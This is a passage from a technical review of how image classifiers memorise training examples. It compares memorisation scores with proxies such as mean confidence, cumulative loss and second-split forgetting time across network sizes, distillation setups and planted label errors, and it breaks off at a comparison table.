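The average memorisation scores that Lukasik and colleagues measured also rise and then fall slightly, but they peak earlier, at ResNet-20. This is probably because their networks were trained on 35,000 images, while those in the table were trained on all 50,000. Fewer images are easier to fit, so a shallower network can fit nearly all of them. This would also explain why the in-sample accuracy they report levels off at about 100% after ResNet-20, even though the ResNet-20 in the table fits only 90% of its training images.

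On ImageNet, the average memorisation score rises with every increase in model size. The MobileNets never fit the whole training set, so their in-sample accuracy keeps rising, and rises faster than their held-out accuracy. The results on the two datasets are consistent, because average memorisation rises with size until a classifier fits its training data, and after that it falls whenever test accuracy improves.

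Finding that sufficiently large models memorise less on average is therefore almost the same as finding that they generalise better. One trained network and a test set are enough to estimate the average, so a proxy is useful only for the scores of individual images.

A proxy could also easily get the average wrong. Training accuracy in the final epoch is a very crude proxy that counts an image as easy if the network classifies it correctly. By that measure, CIFAR-100 images get steadily easier from ResNet-8 to ResNet-44, while average memorisation triples.

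The only other measurements across sizes are in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, which estimated scores for three depths of ResNet on CIFAR-100. Scores fell markedly from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. But the two deeper networks also overfitted, which normally widens the gap between training and test accuracy and would raise the average score, so the fall is hard to interpret without knowing how well each network fitted its training images. The width results are easier to interpret. As a ResNet-18 got wider, the average score soon levelled off, while the highest scores kept growing.

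Language models rarely fit their training text completely. As with ImageNet models, larger ones memorise more, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024).

### Scores near 0 and near 1

An average of 0.29 could mean that every image scores 0.29, or that 29% of the images score 1 and the rest score 0. Feldman and Zhang had already seen that real scores are closer to the second case, with one cluster near 0 and another near 1. Lukasik and colleagues found that both clusters grow with network size. On CIFAR-100, the histogram for small networks has a hump at intermediate scores. As the networks get deeper, this hump moves towards 1 and more images collect near 0.

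The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, in ResNets and MobileNets, and in networks made wider instead of deeper. It also happened in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) re-estimated the scores for CIFAR-100 and again found two peaks, but did not vary model size.

The growth near 0 is expected, because a larger network correctly classifies more images that it hasn't trained on. The growth near 1 is more surprising. In-sample accuracy doesn't fall as networks get deeper, so a higher score on an already fitted image means that held-out accuracy on that image has fallen, even though the networks get better overall.

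The two peaks are also a sign that networks tend to be right or wrong on the same images. If networks that never trained on an image get it right with probability q, two independently trained ones are both right or both wrong with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.9 when q is 0.95. Networks therefore disagree most on images with intermediate scores and mostly agree on images with scores near either end.

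### Which images larger networks memorise more

Because the average and the histogram can't show which images move, Lukasik and colleagues followed each CIFAR-100 image from ResNet-8 to ResNet-110. They sorted the trajectories into four main types (constant, increasing, decreasing and cap-shaped, meaning that the score rises and then falls) and treated small changes as no change. The shares depend heavily on what counts as small:

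| Trajectory | Ignoring changes below 0.05 | Ignoring changes below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Cap-shaped | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These numbers don't support the abstract's claim that most examples become less memorised in larger models. With the 0.10 threshold, almost three times as many images rise in memorisation as fall. Even if every cap-shaped trajectory counts as a fall, the falling images make up 46% of the dataset at one threshold and 29% at the other. Lukasik and colleagues kept the claim in the abstract when they published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, but their appendix reports that in most cases the score doesn't change significantly with depth.

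The abstract may be describing a narrower range of sizes. A ResNet-8 fits only two-thirds of its training images, and an image that it never fits has a score near 0. If the series starts there, many scores rise only because larger networks fit more images. From ResNet-20 onwards the average score falls, and the share of images whose scores fall could be larger. The published shares cover the whole series, so they don't show whether this is the case.

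The 0.05 threshold is also smaller than the noise. For an image with a held-out accuracy of 0.25, the standard error is 0.04 at one network size and 0.056 for the difference between two sizes. Many images' scores must therefore appear to rise or fall by 0.05 by chance, and a series of seven noisy scores will often seem to change direction. This is consistent with the "other" group shrinking from 12.1% to 1.6% when the threshold is raised to 0.10. The 0.10 column is more trustworthy, although 0.10 is still less than two standard errors of the difference for such an image.

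The increasing group grows by 12 points when the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.10, probably mostly because some cap-shaped images are reclassified as increasing. For example, an image whose score rises by 0.4 and then drops by 0.07 counts as cap-shaped at a threshold of 0.05 but as increasing at 0.10.

Examples of each type show what the trajectories mean. Lukasik and colleagues list the predictions for images that a ResNet-20 already fits when it trains on them. The table gives how often networks chose the image's own label without having trained on it, and the score that this implies for a network that fits the image:

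| Label in the dataset | Held-out, ResNet-20 | Held-out, ResNet-110 | Implied score, ResNet-20 | Implied score, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porcupine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plain | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Lion | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Willow tree | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Telephone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Shark | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The porcupine picture is easy for models of every size. The plain and the lion are difficult pictures with correct labels. A ResNet-20 most often classifies the plain as a caterpillar, but a ResNet-110 labels it correctly.

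The willow tree's score rises with network size instead. ResNet-20s classify the image as a willow tree 74% of the time and a forest 21% of the time, while ResNet-110s predict willow tree 20% of the time and forest 75%. The picture shows both, so "forest" is a reasonable answer. The larger networks are no worse at recognising trees, but they favour "forest" and can produce "willow tree" only by memorising the label. The telephone's score rises because larger networks classify it as a television, and the shark's rises because they divide their predictions between shark, dolphin and whale.

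Some of the images whose scores rise are mislabelled or unclear. Among the ImageNet images with the largest rises, one labelled "tent" shows a dog, and several labelled "bubble" have no obvious bubbles.

Lukasik and colleagues suggest that ambiguous images often have an easy label and a hard one, and that small networks predict the easy label while large ones move towards the hard one. The memorisation score would then fall with network size if the dataset uses the hard label, because the larger network generalises to it, and rise if the dataset uses the easy one. This would explain why they found ambiguous images both among those whose scores rise and among those whose scores fall. It is an interpretation of selected examples, and they didn't test it on images with known alternative labels.

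They illustrate the falling trajectories with a two-dimensional toy problem. Points of one class form a ring, and points of the other class lie outside it, except for a few outliers in the middle of the ring. They remove one outlier from the training data and train a small network (one wide hidden layer) and a larger one (four hidden layers). The small network draws separate patches around the remaining outliers, so it often misclassifies the missing one. The larger network draws one connected region around them, so it usually classifies the missing outlier correctly. The memorisation score therefore falls as the network grows.

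The toy problem covers only one of the two movements, because its outliers all have the same label and support one another. It has no example like the willow tree, whose neighbours have a different label.

Lukasik and colleagues propose using a rise in a group of images' average score with network size as a sign that the group may have bad labels. This depends on the images with rising scores being mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, and it could work only once the networks fit their training data. On ImageNet, the average score of the whole training set rises with network size, but this is not evidence about the quality of its labels.

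### Why the proxies miss the change

Lukasik and colleagues repeated the analysis with two proxies, mean confidence and prediction depth, for CIFAR-100 networks of different sizes. Prediction depth had a correlation above 0.7 with the memorisation score at every size they compared, which made it a reasonable proxy by the usual standard.

Neither proxy showed the trends. The histograms of both have a single peak at every network size, and most images have a high mean confidence. Most images also have similar proxy values in a ResNet-8 and a ResNet-56, especially for mean confidence, whereas a noticeable group has a low memorisation score in the ResNet-8 and a much higher one in the ResNet-56. Prediction depth stayed roughly constant for the sunflower pictures whose memorisation scores rose or fell most.

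Lukasik and colleagues measured prediction depth with linear classifiers on averaged features, because the nearest-neighbour probes take too much computation for large networks and datasets. In a check on CIFAR-10 the two versions mostly agreed, but the linear version gave fewer images a depth of 0 and moved some of the shallowest images up by as many as three layers, so it may have hidden a cluster of easy images at the low end. The change of method can't explain the result for mean confidence, which doesn't use probes.

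Jiang and colleagues warned against using mean confidence to approximate the finer features of the C-score. Lukasik and colleagues compare the situation to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly identical correlations that look very different on a graph.

They don't explain in detail why the proxies fail. The definitions suggest two reasons, but these are inferences that nobody has tested directly.

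One reason is that averaging over a training run narrows the range of values. The CIFAR networks trained for 450 epochs, with a tenfold cut in the learning rate after epochs 200, 300 and 400. If a network gives an image's label a probability near 1 from epoch 200 onwards, its mean confidence is at least about 250/450, or 0.56, whatever happened earlier. The "forest" that looks like a road, with a memorisation score near 1, would then get a value between 0.56 and 1, and so would an ordinary sunflower. The memorisation score can reach both ends of its range because it compares two sets of finished networks. Mean confidence cannot get near 0 in a network that eventually fits everything, so it cannot have a second peak there.

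The other reason is that mean confidence probably rises for all difficult images as networks grow, while held-out accuracy, which the proxy doesn't measure, rises for some and falls for others. Larger networks fit difficult training images more easily, as the rise in training accuracy from 0.66 to 1.00 shows, so they probably also fit them sooner, which raises mean confidence.

Take the plain and the willow tree, and suppose that both have a probability of 0.2 until the network fits them and 1 afterwards. If a ResNet-20 fits them at epoch 250 and a ResNet-110 at epoch 200, then:

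| | Mean confidence, ResNet-20 | Mean confidence, ResNet-110 | Score, ResNet-20 | Score, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Willow tree | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The fitting times are invented, and the scores are implied by the published predictions. Mean confidence rises slightly for both pictures, which would suggest slightly less memorisation. The plain's score falls by 0.64, but the willow tree's rises by 0.54.

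A uniform shift like this barely affects the ranking of the images, so the correlation at each size can stay high. Most of that correlation comes from the many images that are easy or hard at every size, which the proxies rank correctly. Too few images change places between a small and a large network to lower the correlation much, but those are the images that show what larger networks memorise.

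Prediction depth has the same weakness, since Lukasik and colleagues computed it for training images in networks that had trained on them.

### Distillation

Knowledge distillation is a common way to get a good small network. One trains the small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a large trained network, the teacher, gives to all the classes, as well as or instead of the dataset's labels. Students often have higher test accuracy than the same network trained on the labels alone.

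Lukasik and colleagues measured what this does to memorisation. For each of the random subsets, they trained the teacher on the same images as the student. Otherwise, the teacher's probabilities could have passed on information about images that the student was supposed not to have seen. The table compares CIFAR-100 networks trained on the labels with students of a ResNet-110:

| Network | Ordinary training: train / test | Gap | Distilled: train / test | Gap |
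|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-14 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.98 / 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-44 | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-56 | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.75 | 0.24 |

Distillation narrows the gap between training and test accuracy at every size, and memorisation scores fall accordingly. The three deepest students have lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than with ordinary training. But the ResNet-14 and ResNet-20 students fit their training images so much less well that their test accuracy falls too, so lower memorisation doesn't guarantee a better network. With a ResNet-56 as the teacher, these two students reach test accuracies of 0.69 and 0.71, which are higher than with ordinary training.

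Distillation mainly reduces memorisation of images that the ordinary small network had memorised heavily, and the reduction is strongest when the teacher is much larger than the student. Low memorisation scores stay low. Lukasik and colleagues also checked the trajectories of the images that a ResNet-32 memorised less after distillation from a ResNet-110. Of these images, 97.2% had increasing trajectories, compared with 17.5% of the whole dataset, and 2.3% had cap-shaped ones. None had constant or decreasing trajectories.

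A small part of this is built in, because a score that is always near 0 can't fall much. That can't explain why images with cap-shaped score curves are nearly absent, since they make up almost a third of the dataset and have substantial scores at some model sizes.

This result helps reconcile distillation with Feldman's argument that accurate classifiers must memorise. His argument applies to rare but correctly labelled images, whereas distillation mostly affects ambiguous or mislabelled ones. Memorising the label of a willow tree that looks like a forest does little to help classify other images. Lukasik and colleagues hypothesise that distillation leaves the student more capacity for images it can generalise to, but their experiments show only which images distillation affects.

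The teacher's size seems to matter little. Students of different teachers showed similar reductions in memorisation, and a ResNet-32 also memorised less when it learned from another ResNet-32. This suggests that the reduction comes from training on probabilities spread over several classes. A ResNet-32 teacher has no more capacity than its student, but it can still assign some probability to "forest" for the willow tree.

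Proxies would probably be misleading for this intervention. All the students in the table have lower training accuracy than the same networks after ordinary training, so there are more images whose labels they never fit. These images' high final loss and low mean confidence would look like memorisation, although their memorisation scores are low.

### Training sets of growing size

Learning speed is also hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how many times a network must process an image to memorise it, which equals the number of epochs. They trained small convolutional networks on nested subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 3,125 to 50,000 images, with true labels, random labels, or random pixels in place of the photographs. Random labels are a clean test case because there is nothing to generalise from,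 so a network can fit them only by memorising.

If a network stored each image separately, the number of presentations per image wouldn't depend on how many other images there were. Instead it fell as the dataset grew, even for random labels. With a fixed batch size of 108, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

t = a + b/n

where n is the number of training images. The constant b was nearly the same in all three versions, between 72,000 and 78,000. The constant a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. Setting b to 75,000 gives these epoch counts:

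| Training data | 3,125 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 53 | 31 |

Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of image presentations in the run, an + b. One way to read this is that every run needs about 75,000 presentations, or some 700 weight updates, to get started, whatever the data, and then a fixed number of presentations per image. A larger dataset spreads the initial presentations over more images. Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism, but they list several measurements that might.

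Within one dataset size, learning time orders examples as a proxy should, since true labels take far fewer presentations to learn than random ones. This order does not hold across sizes. A network that fits random labels still gets only about 10% of held-out ones right, because it can only guess among ten classes. Its memorisation scores therefore average about 0.9 for both 3,125 and 50,000 images, while the learning time drops from 59 epochs to 36. An ordinary image in the smallest dataset takes about as long to learn as a random label in the largest.

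Part of that similarity is legitimate, because networks trained on fewer images generalise less well and so have to memorise more true labels. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* reports higher scores on smaller parts of CIFAR-10, as expected from earlier work. The number of classes had a stronger effect. When a ResNet-18 was trained on the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the scores for images from the first ten classes rose with each increase. This may be because a network of fixed size has to learn more general features to tell more classes apart, which leaves more unusual images to memorise.

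Larger datasets also need larger networks to memorise them. Attri and Guth varied the width from a sixteenth to eight times that of their basic network. For random labels at the fixed batch size, the width needed grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images, so sixteen times as many images needed about three times the width. Average memorisation should therefore start to fall at a larger network size for larger datasets, which agrees with the difference between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

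These results come from single runs of a small network without data augmentation, and Attri and Guth present their formula as a description of five dataset sizes, not as a general law. The effect also depends on the batch size. When they increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, true and random labels still took fewer presentations in larger datasets, but the advantage disappeared for random pixels, and networks given a quarter or more of the dataset did not finish memorising it within 100 epochs.

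### Transformers and the newer proxies

All the size series described above use convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them using attention, have since become a common alternative. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) computed memorisation scores for two of them, ViT-Small (about 22 million weights) and Swin-Tiny (about 28 million). On CIFAR-100, the scores were distributed much like those of a ResNet-50. Mean confidence remained the best of the five proxies tested, with Spearman correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 in absolute value, so the strong correlations at a single size carry over to transformers.

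These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the score measures the effect of removing an image from the later training on CIFAR, when the network has already learned a great deal from similar photographs. On CIFAR-10 the average score was 0.09 for ViT-Small and 0.17 for Swin-Tiny. In a series of pretrained transformers, a trend in the scores could come from differences in how much each size gained from pretraining.

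Zhao and colleagues computed memorisation scores for only one model size in each family. They also compared ViT-Tiny with ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny with Swin-Small to test methods for removing the influence of chosen images. For that comparison they sorted the images with a proxy, holdout retraining. A proxy that is reliable at one size might not be reliable at the next.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the size series with transformers, or to have tested cumulative loss, cumulative gradients or input loss curvature across a series of network sizes. Cumulative loss is the most obvious one to test, since it did best in the tests by Ravikumar and colleagues. But the willow tree's cumulative loss would fall if a larger network fitted that picture sooner. Repeating the series would be feasible. At the speed that Zhao and Triantafillou reported for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100,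 training 400 models of each size would take one graphics processor about 700 hours, or a month.

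## Experiments with planted errors and removed examples

A proxy can flag an image as hard but doesn't show why. The person using it often can't tell either, because nobody knows for certain which labels in a real dataset are wrong. Some researchers have therefore made examples hard on purpose, for instance by changing a known set of labels, and checked which scores detect them. Others have deleted the images that a score ranks highest or lowest and retrained the network.

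### Kinds of hard example

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, separate mislabelled, rare and complex examples. Rare examples come from a subpopulation with few members in the dataset. Complex examples come from a group that takes more data or a more complicated function to learn, such as colour photographs in a collection that also contains handwritten digits. Ambiguous examples, such as an image of a willow tree that could equally be labelled a forest, are a fourth kind.

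These kinds of image have different memorisation scores, even in a network that fits every training label. A mislabelled image usually scores near 1, because a network that never trained on it predicts the true class. A rare image also scores high if nothing else in the data points to its label. An ambiguous image can score anywhere, depending on which of its possible labels the dataset uses. A complex image can score near 0, since a network may learn images like it slowly and still classify new ones correctly. A proxy that only detects slow learning should therefore overestimate how much complex images are memorised.

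### Planted wrong labels

Toneva and colleagues changed the labels of a random 20% of CIFAR-10 and counted forgetting events. The most forgotten images were ones with changed labels. The network either forgot each relabelled image at least once or never learned it, so none counted as unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels, so the wrong labels, not the images themselves, caused the difference.

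In another test, reported in their appendix, they added random noise to 20% of the images, with a spread ten times that of the pixel values, but kept the correct labels. The forgetting counts of these images were distributed much like those of the mislabelled ones. A high count therefore doesn't distinguish an image with a wrong label from an unreadable image with a correct label.

Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of CIFAR-10, then ranked the images by confidence and by binary accuracy, both averaged over training. More than 95% of the lowest-ranked quarter had random labels, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Forgetting counts were not competitive.

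Most later tests report the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ravikumar and colleagues planted between 1% and 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared cumulative loss with five other methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-100, 1% wrong | CIFAR-100, 10% wrong |
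|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.892 | 0.866 |
| Confident learning | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| In-confidence at the end of training | 0.878 | 0.653 | 0.726 | 0.688 |
| First correct epoch | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.520 |

Confident learning flags labels that disagree with predictions from cross-validation. It is the only method in the table that uses held-out predictions, yet it does much worse than cumulative loss. It has only one such prediction per image, from a network trained on two-thirds of the data.

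Cumulative loss has excellent AUROCs, but a high AUROC can still mean a long list to check when errors are rare. With 1% wrong labels, CIFAR-10 has 500 planted errors and 49,500 other images. An AUROC of 0.9845 means that, on average, about 770 of those other images rank above each planted error. A few badly misplaced errors could account for most of that average, so the AUROC doesn't determine how many of the top 500 images are mislabelled. Some of the images ranked above the planted errors may also have been mislabelled in the original dataset.

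The first correct epoch does no better than chance, but other measures of learning speed do better. With 10% of labels wrong, Maini and colleagues measured 0.740 on CIFAR-10 and 0.700 on CIFAR-100 for the epoch after which the network always classifies the image correctly. Binary accuracy reached about 0.90 on both datasets.

Maini and colleagues' results for forgetting counts seem to contradict those of Toneva and colleagues. The AUROC was 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 0.38 on MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. Values below 0.5 mean that wrong labels tended to have fewer forgetting events than correct ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that a network often learns a wrong label so late that it has little time to forget it. Differences in training length and ranking may also matter. Maini and colleagues stopped after five epochs of perfect training accuracy, or after at most 100 epochs, whereas Toneva and colleagues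 trained for 200 epochs and put images that the network never learned at the top of the ranking.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why networks learn wrong labels late. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network on data in which each example combines a signal tied to its true label with unrelated noise. The network first fits all the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. Once the loss on the correct examples is small, the noise dominates the gradient, and the network uses it to memorise the wrong labels.

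Whether a network learns correct labels before wrong ones depends on the training procedure. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports an MNIST experiment in which every update used the whole training set. With 5% or 20% wrong labels, the network was more accurate on the wrong labels than on the correct ones after the first epoch. The proposed explanation is that an update can lower the loss per example more on the small group with wrong labels. With small batches, each batch contains different wrong labels, and the advantage weakens or disappears. Proxies based on early training therefore depend on mini-batch training, which nearly everyone uses.

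With mini-batches, a score can pick out mislabelled examples within a few epochs. *LiLAW* (2025) tests an existing score, the area under the margin, on CIFAR-100 with half the labels changed. This score is the average gap between the network's raw output for an example's given label and its highest raw output for any other class. Its AUROC for detecting the changed labels was 0.968 after three epochs and 0.964 after ten.

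### Removing examples

Toneva and colleagues also tested whether the images a network never forgets are needed for training. They deleted images from CIFAR-10 in order of forgetting count, starting with the lowest, and retrained from scratch each time. Deleting 30% left test accuracy about the same, and deleting 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas random deletion lowered it quickly. On MNIST they could delete up to 80% without lowering accuracy. A WideResNet also performed almost as well when trained without the 30% of images that a ResNet-18 forgot least often.

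Toneva and colleagues then deleted blocks of 5,000 images, moving from the least forgotten to the most forgotten. Over most of the range, deleting more-forgotten images did more harm to the network, but the harm shrank again for the most forgotten blocks. They suggest that some of the most forgotten images hurt the network and may be outliers or mislabelled.

Jiang and colleagues saw a similar reversal on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, when they deleted the hardest images, those with the lowest C-scores. Accuracy rose at first but began to fall after about 10,000 deletions. The wrongly labelled images were mostly at the very bottom of the ranking, and just above them were correctly labelled but rare images that the network needed. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, deleting low-ranked images was no better than deleting images at random.

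This experiment ranked images by C-score. A proxy that matched the C-score perfectly would have given the same result, so approximating it more closely can't solve the problem. Held-out accuracy is low for both mislabelled and rare images, but removing mislabelled images improves the network, while removing rare ones can make it worse. The effect of deleting hard images therefore depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

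Training more often on hard images hasn't clearly helped either. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained networks, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, on retinal scans and bird photographs, and fitted a forgetting rate for each image. The rates were moderately repeatable between runs of the same network, with Spearman correlations of 0.37 to 0.59, but the correlation between the two networks was only 0.30 on the retinal scans. Daga and Ramu then sampled the most easily forgotten images up to 28 times as often as others. None of 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. With three runs per method, they could detect only gains of about four percentage points or more, so a smaller benefit is possible.

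### Second-split forgetting

Maini and colleagues tried to tell the kinds apart using the two-stage training described earlier, in which a network fits one random half of the data and then trains only on the other half. They recorded two times for each image in the first half. Its learning time is the epoch in the first stage at which the network settles on the right label. Its forgetting time is the epoch in the second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly.

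Three experiments each planted one kind of difficulty, and the second also included some wrong labels. The first used CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels in each half. The network learned many of the wrong labels at the same time as correct ones, but in the second stage it quickly forgot the wrong labels and never forgot a large share of the correct ones.

The experiment on complexity combined MNIST and CIFAR-10 into one dataset, with 10% wrong labels in both parts. The network learned many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs as slowly as it learned wrong labels. In the second stage it forgot the wrong labels but still classified the photographs correctly. Learning speed therefore doesn't separate many correctly labelled photographs from wrong labels, although a network could classify most of those photographs without having trained on them.

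To test the effect of rarity, they used the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each made up of five narrower classes. Within every category they kept 500 images of one class, 250 of another, then 125, 64 and 32. They averaged over 20 random versions of the dataset so that differences in difficulty between classes would cancel out. Learning time closely followed group size, with smaller groups learned later, but forgetting time had little to do with group size.

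The table below shows the pattern in an artificial dataset with all three kinds. Its memorisation scores follow from the definition, assuming the network fits every label.

| Kind | Expected memorisation score | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Near 1 | Learned late | Forgotten quickly |
| Rare | High | Learned late | Forgotten slowly |
| Complex | Low, given enough similar examples | Learned late | Never forgotten |

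Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many more weights than examples. The second half of the data contains many examples similar to a mislabelled one, all with the correct label, so every update on them pushes the model's prediction for the mislabelled example away from the wrong label. The second half contains nothing similar to a rare example, and updates on unrelated examples barely affect the prediction for it, so the model keeps that prediction for much longer. The proof assumes that the second half has no wrong labels or rare examples of its own.

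If training on the second half continues forever, the linear model forgets the rare example too. By then the first half has no influence, so the model makes the same predictions as one trained only on the second half. For images in the first half, these are held-out predictions, which other proxies lack. In this limit, the forgotten examples are the memorised ones, and how quickly the model forgets them separates wrong labels from rare cases. Real training stops long before this limit. The second stage also needs a suitable learning rate. If the rate is very small, a large network learns the new data without forgetting the old, and if it is very large, the network can forget everything.

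The result also depends on the random split. If the dataset has only two images of a rare bird, they land in different halves about half the time. When they do, the network trains on one in the second stage, which may help it remember the other.

The paper describes forgetting time as better than the alternatives at finding wrong labels on every dataset, but its own numbers don't support that. They are AUROCs for datasets with 10% wrong labels:

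| Dataset | Learning time | Binary accuracy | Mean confidence | Forgetting time | Both times combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

Forgetting time beats both binary accuracy and mean confidence only on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Ravikumar and colleagues measured almost the same values for forgetting time as Maini and colleagues did, and cumulative loss did much better on both CIFAR datasets. So for finding random label errors, the second stage of training that forgetting time requires isn't worth the extra compute.

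Forgetting time is more useful than learning time for choosing what to delete. On clean CIFAR-10, deleting the latest-learned images hurt accuracy more than random deletion did, while deleting the earliest-forgotten ones hurt it less. With planted errors, deleting the earliest-forgotten images improved accuracy, and deleting the latest-learned ones was little better than random. The improvement was largest, up to 10 percentage points, when the first half was poor synthetic images from an older kind of image generator and the second half was real CIFAR-10 images.

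Forgetting can also show what a network relies on. A network trained to tell horses from planes quickly forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, which suggests it used the background as a clue. These images have correct labels, so quick forgetting doesn't always mean a wrong label.

### Errors that resemble real ones

A random wrong label is usually absurd, such as a frog labelled as a truck. Human mistakes are more often plausible, and plausible mistakes are harder to find.

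Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, tested 13 scores on eight planted kinds of difficulty, mainly in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of altered images and the network, which gave more than 14,000 set-ups. Most scores easily found uniformly random labels and images swapped in from an unrelated dataset. They were much worse at finding plausible errors, such as a car labelled as a truck, and correctly labelled but unusual pictures, made by shifting or enlarging the object. Scores that track the network's probabilities or margins during training did best overall. All the scores got worse as the share of hard images approached half. Seedat and colleagues stress that none of them can identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

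Some wrong labels even make an image easier to learn. *Late Stopping* (2023) cleans a dataset by discarding the examples that a network learns late. It wrongly discards some images from rare subclasses. It also misses mislabelled images that look like typical members of the wrong class, because their loss is lower with the wrong label than with the correct one. The telephone that larger networks mistake for a television would be such an image if an annotator had labelled it "television". A large network would probably predict that label without training on the picture, so the memorisation score would be low although the label is wrong.

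Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, try to separate wrong labels from difficult but correctly labelled pictures using one ordinary training run. They found that both kinds can keep a high entropy throughout training, with nearly identical curves. However, the network's prediction mostly keeps disagreeing with a wrong label, while it comes to agree with a hard but correct one. Their score therefore adds up the entropy over all epochs, with a positive sign when the prediction matches the label and a negative sign when it doesn't.

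The sign raised the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, from 52% to 73% on prostate tissue images with 10% plausible errors. On photographs of skin lesions, it raised the score from 35% to 48%. That was the best result of the 11 methods compared, but it is still poor, and far below what the AUROCs on CIFAR would suggest. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, the score reached 81%.

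The formula's weakness is that it counts strong disagreement with a label for less than weak disagreement. With two classes, a network that is 99% sure the label is wrong adds −0.06 to the total, while one that leans only slightly against the label adds −0.69. The score worked on these images because the network stayed unsure about the mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues exclude ambiguous images, where annotators could reasonably disagree, and neither Maini and colleagues nor Seedat and colleagues plant any.

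### Duplicates

Ravikumar and colleagues also added 250 duplicate images to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested how well different proxies found them. Cumulative loss had AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.989 respectively, compared with 0.954 and 0.964 for curvature and 0.849 and 0.794 for second-split forgetting time.

This result is surprising for a memorisation proxy, because duplicates with the same label score near zero on the measure that the proxy is meant to approximate. Training on the same picture twice per epoch should also lower its loss. The planted copies presumably had conflicting labels, since it is hard to see how a high loss could otherwise identify them. In the unmodified CIFAR-100, many of the images with the highest cumulative loss are duplicates with different labels, such as "crab" and "spider".

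A network can't fit both labels of such a pair. If it gives "crab" probability p, "spider" gets at most 1 − p, so the average loss on the two copies is at least 0.69, the value at p = 0.5. Ordinary images eventually reach a loss near 0, so these pairs rise to the top of the ranking.

Identical pictures with contradictory labels have lower memorisation scores than their high cumulative loss suggests. Each network gets at most one of the two labels right, so the pair's in-sample accuracies add up to at most 1 and their memorisation scores average at most about 0.5. A single mislabelled picture that the network fits can score close to 1, yet it has a lower cumulative loss. Because the network can't fit both contradictory labels, their cumulative loss stays high, which makes it a good way to detect them but also makes it overstate how far the network has memorised them.

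### From finding errors to measuring memorisation

It is tempting to treat success at finding planted errors as evidence that a proxy measures memorisation, since networks memorise wrong labels. The two abilities can be compared on CIFAR-100:

| Proxy | AUROC for planted errors (10%) | Pearson correlation with the memorisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.990 | 0.79 |
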